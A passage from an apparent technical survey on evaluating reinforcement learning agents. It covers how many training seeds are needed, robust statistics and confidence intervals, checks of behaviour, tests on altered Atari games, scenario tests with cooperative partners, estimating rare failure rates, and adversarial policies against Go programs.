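| Runs above 1 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

A's mean is more than twice B's, but only because of one score of 9.5. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores from all the runs and averages the rest. B's interquartile mean is slightly higher than A's. The median also resists outliers, but it ignores most of the scores. An algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median.

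A stratified bootstrap interval shows how uncertain such a summary is. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. It then recomputes the summary and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For algorithm A, one draw could be 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 in one game and 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2 in the other, with a mean of 0.66. Another could include the 9.5 twice and have a mean near 3, so the interval for the mean would be very wide.

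Resampling within each game keeps every game in the summary, and pooling many games makes the method usable with few runs. Three runs of one game allow only 10 different resamples, while three runs of each of 26 games allow 10²⁶. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were accurate with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Even 30 runs were sometimes too few for the score on a single game, which fits the advice of Colas and colleagues. The intervals apply only to the games tested, and they become much wider when the games are resampled as well.

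A performance profile shows the whole set of scores instead of one summary. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score above τ:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (1/N) Σₙ 1[ xₘₙ > τ ]

Here M is the number of games, N is the number of runs per game and xₘₙ is the score of run n on game m. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. In the example, B has more runs above 0.5 and A has more above 1, so the two curves cross. Which algorithm is better depends on whether steady scores or occasional high scores matter more.

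The probability of improvement compares every run of one algorithm with every run of the other on the same game and counts a tie as half a win. B wins 12.5 of 16 comparisons with A on game 1 and 5.5 of 16 on game 2. The average is 56%, so B is only slightly more likely than A to win. This measure ignores the size of each win, so changing the 9.5 to 950 would not change it.

### What changed in the Atari rankings

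Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game and compared medians. They trained five well-known algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

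Some published rankings proved unreliable. OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER might be better. CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but its paper had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When the researchers scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL. When both were scored at the end of training, the results strongly favoured DER.

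The median was part of the problem because comparing medians reliably took 50 to 100 runs, and a median from few runs is biased. SPR's expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from its expected median with 100 runs, a gap more than a third as large as its average advantage over DrQ. The interquartile mean was much less biased and needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

Small samples can also hide real progress. SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. Overlapping intervals for two algorithms do not show that they are equal, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference.

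They found similar problems in published results on other benchmarks. On a set of six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On ProcGen, for several reported improvements, a run of the new algorithm had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating a run of the old one.

### Measures that keep the spread

A confidence interval shows how well a study has measured the average. It shrinks with more runs, but the standard deviation between runs does not. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes this distinction and reports 95% intervals, computed as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 multiplier makes the interval too narrow when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues explain that the correct multiplier for three runs is 4.30.

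Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to show how much individual agents vary. Such an interval might contain the scores of 90% of the agents an algorithm could produce, with 95% confidence. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the range from the lowest to the highest score needs at least 46 runs to meet this standard. With ten runs, the confidence that the range contains 90% of agents' scores is only 26%.

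Chan and colleagues measure variation within a run, between runs and between episodes. For each, they report the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the results, and the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Within a run, they also track the drawdown, which is the fall from the highest score so far. If an agent scores 300, then 220, then 140, its largest single drop is 80 but its drawdown is 160.

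The paper applied these measures to five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had similar median returns, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. Both were relatively unreliable once training had finished. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, another extension of DQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari results came from only five runs per game, so the worst fifth was a single run, too few to measure rare failures.

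Flageat and colleagues propose a score that subtracts a penalty for variation between episodes of one fixed policy:

LCB(π) = P − α · S

The lower confidence bound is P − αS, where P is the policy's average return, S is the spread of its returns and α sets how much the user cares about consistency. Despite its name, it does not approach the average as the number of test episodes grows. For example, suppose one robot cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while another cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Even if both have the same average return, most people would prefer the second robot.

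The result depends on how S is measured. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a return from the median, because outliers have little effect on it. Suppose the first robot earns 100 points for a good breakfast and 0 for a burnt one, averaging 85, while the second always earns 85. More than half of the first robot's returns equal its median, so its median absolute deviation is zero and both robots get an LCB of 85. With the standard deviation and α = 1, the first robot's LCB drops to 49. A measure that ignores outliers can therefore miss the failures that make consistency important.

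### When almost nobody gets the average

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the average is a poor guide even with unlimited runs. A player starts with 100 points and bets everything on a fair coin in every round. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%.

The average score grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's points by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely scores are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is about 110, but only one of the four is above the starting score of 100.

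| Rounds | Average points | Median points | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 25% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | About 10²³ | Almost 0 | About 0.01% |

The average rises because a few players win enormous amounts. Including more players would give a more precise estimate of the average, but almost none of them would have a result close to it. Baumann and colleagues also report that when PPO was trained on a version where the agent chooses how much to bet, it learned policies that typically ended with fewer points than they started with.

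Gains and losses compound in this game, while in most benchmark tasks the rewards add up. However, a similar problem arises when a failure ends all future rewards. In another of their examples, a delivery robot earns 90 points per trip on a direct route, with a 1% risk of destruction each time, or 80 points on a safe route. An evaluation that stopped after one trip would favour the direct route, which averages 89 points. Over 100 trips, the direct route averages about 5,650 points, against 8,000 for the safe route, because the robot has only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

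### Cost and rare failures

The main objection to using more seeds is the computing time required. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Their case study took 2,400 to 3,600 days, even though its agents trained for far less time per game.

Each additional seed also adds less precision than the one before. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The average width of the confidence interval was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and the paper concludes that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks. But on two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the later runs varied more. The paper's main results use ten seeds. Five may be enough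 to show a large difference, but similar scores in the first few runs are not a good reason to stop adding seeds.

The interquartile mean needs fewer runs partly because it ignores the worst quarter of them. Patterson and colleagues found rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs scored very badly, so a set of ten runs would have a 60% chance of including no such failure. In another task, some agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode. Even if a fifth of all runs failed this way, the interquartile mean for that task would discard all of them.

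Patterson and colleagues therefore consider this average most useful across many games, where it keeps very easy and very hard games from dominating the result. It does not measure how often training fails, so a paper should report the number of failed runs separately. The failure rate estimated from that number is also uncertain. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%, by the calculation in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a rate as high as 43%.

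### The case against benchmark comparisons

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that ranking algorithms reliably usually takes too much computation and that researchers should rely less on rankings. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds by drawing from these runs.

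Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how the researchers weighted the tasks. When 10 seeds gave a reliable interval, it was too wide to tell the algorithms apart. The researchers advise against using fewer than 100 seeds.

These numbers are much higher than those of Agarwal and colleagues, partly because Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, while Agarwal and colleagues checked each interval separately. The number of seeds needed also depends on how close the best algorithms are in performance. Showing that a new method is far better than one established method may take only a few runs, but fully ranking similar algorithms may take too many to be practical.

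They also object that a ranking does not explain why an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical papers on reinforcement learning at a major conference in 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks, while 35% tested how an algorithm works. As an example of such a test, they studied exploration in a small grid of four rooms, measuring how close each agent's value estimates came to the best possible values in all states, including rarely visited ones. Starting episodes in rarely visited states improved the estimates across more of the grid. The return from the usual start state would not have shown this improvement.

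Such experiments still need repeated runs if their results vary between seeds, and Jordan and colleagues used 100 runs per condition. But researchers can choose a question small enough to answer with the computing they have. Benchmarks remain useful for checking whether an idea also works in larger tasks.

### How many seeds recent papers use

According to Agarwal and colleagues, using five or fewer training runs became common after DQN. The number of runs varies widely in recent papers. *CIG* (2026), on exploration, uses five seeds. It reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, which it calls the accepted method in the field. *GzDRL* also uses five runs per group. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 to 24 seeds, with 8 for its neural-network experiment. Echevarrieta and colleagues used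 30, and the gene-therapy study used 50.

The most expensive experiments tend to use the fewest runs, and several of the language-model studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier had only three. That number may not be typical of the field, but these studies show that better statistical summaries have not always come with more runs.

A reported interval can also leave out variation between seeds. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports results for agents trained with eight seeds on two small control tasks, and states that its intervals cover variation between episodes, not between seeds.

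### What more seeds cannot show about one agent

Training more agents gives a better picture of what an algorithm tends to produce, but it says little about a particular agent that someone has already tested. If scores are roughly normal, the best estimate of an agent's expected return is a weighted average of its own test score and the algorithm's average. The weight on the algorithm's average is

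w = (σₑ²/m) / (σₛ² + σₑ²/m)

Here m is the number of test games. In the earlier example, where σₛ = 20 between agents and σₑ = 50 between one agent's games, the weight is 86% after one game, 38% after ten and 6% after 100.

Suppose the algorithm's average is 300 and one agent averages 340 over ten games. The best estimate of that agent's expected return is about 325, because part of its lead is probably luck. More training seeds would make the algorithm's average more precise, but only more games with this agent would show how good it is.

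The variation between seeds matters again if the engineer plans to retrain the agent, for example whenever the robot's hardware changes. Each retrained agent is a new sample from the distribution of agents the algorithm can produce. Even after 50 successful runs, the next one could fail, so each new agent needs its own test before anyone uses it.

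## Checking behaviour directly

A test of a newly trained agent can record its behaviour as well as its score. The simplest method is to watch it play. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute would have seen it circling in the lagoon. But people have time to watch only a small part of an agent's play, so what they find depends on which part they see.

### Choosing what to watch

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present an algorithm that picks out the moments when an agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state by the difference between the best and worst action values:

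I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Importance differs from the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If three actions beside a cliff have values of 1.00, 0.99 and −99, the action gap is 0.01 but the importance is 100.

The agents in the experiments played Ms. Pac-Man. They had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games, and their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. The program ran each agent for 50 games and kept the five most important moments as 40-step clips. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better agent.

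The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when viewers compared the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and viewers took this for poor play.

Viewers were also poor judges of how much they had learned. In the one comparison where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, viewers were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a summary has left out. A viewer who knows that an agent scores well may also mistake a clumsy detour for a clever plan. Hiding the scores and deciding in advance what would count as a fault both help.

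HIGHLIGHTS selects clips using the agent's own value estimates. An agent that does not recognise a danger gives every action there a similar value, so the clip that would reveal the problem may never appear. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance measures of this kind tend to pick out extreme behaviour, so they may miss an everyday habit such as a jerky gait. The clips also do not show how often the behaviour in them occurs. HIGHLIGHTS is still used, for example as the baseline for a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

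### Turning a behaviour into a number

Once a viewer suspects a bad habit, the next step is to measure it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with higher numbers for stronger behaviour. Their examples follow a common recipe:

1. Choose the situations in which the behaviour could occur.
2. Collect a fixed set of observations of those situations, from recorded play or by constructing them.
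3. Give each observation to the policy and read off the probability of the relevant actions.
4. Average the results.

For a self-driving car that follows other cars too closely, the measure is

m(π) = E[ 1 − π(slower | o) ], with o drawn from observations close behind another car

If the probability of slowing down is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three such observations, the tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4. The calculation needs no new episodes, so luck during play cannot affect it. The score also has a gradient with respect to the weights, which could help trace a habit to particular training data. Rachum and colleagues propose such methods but do not build them.

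A direct measure of behaviour can still be wrong. The formula counts every action except slowing down as tailgating, even changing lanes, so an agent that always overtakes safely would get a high tailgating score. Counting only the probability of staying in lane at the same or a higher speed would fix this.

The researchers demonstrated their approach with a PPO agent on a simulated four-lane highway. They selected six situations in which the agent had crashed within two steps of turning left, turning right or speeding up. Their collision measure, which they tracked throughout training, is the average probability that the agent would take the same action again in those situations.

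The training run also shows why one behaviour check is not enough. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. A check only at four million steps would have missed this change.

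Choosing the observations is the hardest part. One agent might start to overtake 20 metres behind a car and another at 10 metres, so a test at 20 metres would miss the second agent's overtaking. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, so a single probability cannot describe it.

### Comparing agents on the same states

Researchers can also use a fixed set of states to compare several checkpoints or seeds directly, with the same calculation as for policy churn or behavioural divergence. A count of differing actions is more useful alongside the difference in value between them. Suppose two checkpoints choose different actions in 60 of 1,000 states. In 57 of those states the two actions differ in value by 0.01, and in the other three they differ by 20. The average difference in value is (57 × 0.01 + 3 × 20)/1,000, or about 0.06 per state, and almost all of it comes from the three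 states with the large differences. Researchers should examine those three, preferably by starting both agents there and comparing the returns, since the value estimates may be wrong.

Disagreements between agents can also help in choosing which moments to watch. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make two agents look alike even when their abilities differ greatly, because both agents may consider the same moments important, such as escaping a danger, and act the same way in them. The paper therefore builds its summaries from the states where the agents disagree.

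Rachum and colleagues warn that a policy may choose nonsensical actions in states it never visits, so the states used to compare agents should come from the play of all the agents in the comparison.

### Levels the agent has not seen

All these checks use the game the agent trained on. Changing the game can show whether the agent has learned a general skill or only a response to familiar conditions.

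Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in mazes. They used 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes for training and tested the agents on mazes they had set aside. The training reward reached the maximum of 2.1 per episode in every case, but the test rewards differed widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly.

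The researchers then showed how much agents can memorise. They randomly reversed the reward of each object in the training mazes, so nothing the agents learned about good and bad objects could carry over to new mazes. With few training mazes, agents still earned nearly the maximum reward in training.

Atari researchers often add randomness to their tests, such as by varying the start or sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This exposes an agent that replays a fixed list of moves. But Zhang and colleagues found that such randomness does not necessarily reveal that an agent has memorised its levels, because an agent can learn to cope with small disturbances in mazes it knows. To measure how well an agent plays new levels, researchers need to test it on levels it has not seen.

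### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Most Atari games have no supply of new levels, but researchers can alter the existing ones. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this with Pong in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found a surprising fault in how agents play it.

Researchers built agents that make decisions using a readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree positioned the agent's paddle largely by the height of the opponent's paddle, not the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

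To test whether ordinary deep networks used the same shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The unfamiliar picture might explain part of this drop for the deep networks, but they also lost most of their skill when the opponent stayed visible and stopped moving after it returned the ball.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of altered games based on this approach. The games' source code is not available, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory during play. For the Pong test, it holds the opponent's paddle in place while the ball travels towards the agent. The table shows average scores for PPO agents from three seeds and for at least three people who had practised on the original game.

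| Change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
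| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In the third column, PPO agents trained on the altered Pong scored 18.1, so the game was not too hard for the algorithm. The original agents, in the second column, failed because of what they had learned.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to learn to stay at the bottom and fight. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points. PPO scored zero even when it trained on the altered game, so the result does not show that the original agents relied on a misleading cue.

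Researchers who know about a shortcut can sometimes remove it. When the researchers left the opponent out of their decision-tree agents' inputs, the agents learned to play Pong whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

### Agents that fail at easier games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concentrates on changes that should make games easier, because a lower score on a harder game is not surprising. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Their scores on the altered version were clearly higher in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man.

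The agents' scores mostly fell. IMPALA, which trains on experience from many copies of a game at once, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The other deep networks lost even more. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped with new colours but still failed after most changes to the rules or the layout.

The contrast with people is probably somewhat exaggerated. The human players always played the altered game last, after more practice, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' weights were fixed. An agent can also lose a large share of its score and still score highly. On a broader set of altered games, IMPALA still averaged above expert human players. A drop in score on an altered game shows that the agent depends on some feature of its training conditions, which matters only if that feature could change in use.

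### Maps of what an agent looks at

A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. They showed that the opponent's paddle mattered but not how the agents used it, so saliency maps can miss a shortcut, although they seem quicker than changing the game.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations drawn from them are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They propose treating each explanation as a hypothesis. If a map suggests that an agent aims at a certain object, the researcher moves or removes the object and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Hiding the opponent in Pong was a test of this kind. Atrey and colleagues tested three types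 of map on Atari games and concluded that the maps are useful for exploring ideas but do not explain behaviour.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

Researchers have begun to report how language models behave in games as well as how they score. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, the player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The models' weights stay fixed, so an agent can improve only by using its record of earlier episodes. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes, but the rules stay the same.

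Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash learned differently, although their average best scores were almost equal, at 72.5 and 72.0 on a normalised scale. The researchers also measured how many points each model gained per episode, with and without changes to the game.

| Model | Average best score | Gain per episode, same situation | Gain per episode, changed situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 3.16 | 3.57 |
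| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 4.50 | 2.76 |

Gemini learned faster when the situation repeated exactly, and Qwen learned faster when it changed. The size of these differences is uncertain because each game had about three trials. In the game logs, some agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed, which may be one cause of slow learning after a change.

The logs also help explain individual failures. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent stated the rules correctly but assigned rooms to guests one at a time, leaving no safe room for a later guest. A low score alone would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the rules or planned badly.

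The agents repeated themselves more than the best human players did. In games that stayed the same, the similarity between the action sequences of consecutive episodes averaged 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a worse episode, agents set a new personal best in the next one 22% of the time and people 33% of the time. However, the people were the top three of 21 to 30 participants in each game, ranked by their best score. This selection favours players who set new personal bests, which may partly explain the difference in personal bests.

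### Tests with a difficult partner

Some agents have to work with people, whose habits vary more than game levels do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed the software engineering practice of writing small tests for unusual inputs. Their agents play a version of Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup.

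The researchers listed situations that could cause trouble and turned them into scenarios in which the right action is obvious. In one scenario, the partner has stopped moving, so the agent should take over the partner's work. In another, the agent blocks a partner who insists on delivering a soup, so it should step aside. Each scenario has several versions with slightly different positions, because irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does. The researchers also watched and played with trained agents to find more situations. They ran each test 50 times.

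No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. The tests also led to different conclusions from the average reward with a varied set of simulated partners. Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games generally raised the test scores, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated partner raised the reward but left the test scores about the same as training with one kind.

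To check the tests themselves, the researchers ran a hand-written planning program on them. It passed 86% of the tests of unusual situations and 95% of those with awkward partners, so these tests can be passed. It also passed 75% of the tests that were supposed to require memory of the partner's earlier actions, although it has almost no memory. An agent can therefore pass many of the memory tests without the ability they were meant to measure.

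Scenario tests cover only problems that someone has thought of. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with more than one reasonable action, which are common in real cooperation. They warn that even a perfect score on their tests would not prove an agent robust.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent plays 100 episodes without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 3%. If the rate is p and episodes are independent, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

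(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For n = 100, the exact answer is 2.95%.

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows how impractical this can become. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of crash-free driving, a carmaker needs to know that the crash rate is below one in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 million test miles without a crash.

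The rule applies only to the weights tested, and only if the test episodes resemble those the agent will meet in use. An agent that will keep learning also needs a test of nearby weights, such as the left-tail probability.

### Searching for rare failures

Looking for failures where they are most likely takes far fewer episodes than random testing. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid had trained for.

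Their method uses the fact that the agent fell much more often early in training:

1. Record every start position during training and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the chance of a fall from a given start position.
3. Draw many possible start positions and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance.
4. Repeat with new positions until the agent falls.

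Across five humanoid agents, this search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing and about 10,000 for retrying the start positions that had caused falls in training. In a driving simulator, the search found a crash after 5 episodes and random testing after 1,000.

A search shows that failures exist but not how common they are, because it deliberately picks difficult cases. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues give each failure a weight that corrects for this choice:

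estimated rate = (1/n) Σ (p(x) / q(x)) · c

Here p(x) is the normal probability of start position x, q(x) is its probability in the test, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of start positions are difficult, and the agent falls in one in ten episodes that begin there and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. In a test of 1,000 episodes where half the starts are difficult, it should fall about 50 times. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the agent would fall once on average, with a 37% chance of no falls.

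The search works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If training removed the old faults and introduced a new one, the second network would have no examples of the new fault and might direct the search elsewhere. The method also varies only the starting conditions, so it may not find failures that depend on what another player does later.

### Opponents trained to win

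An opponent can search for failures throughout a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

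KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but they did not steer the game towards the positions it handles badly. Even thousands of wins against them would not show how often it would lose to an opponent that does. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. Testing a repaired program requires a new search for attacks, since a program that beats the old attacker may still lose to a new one.
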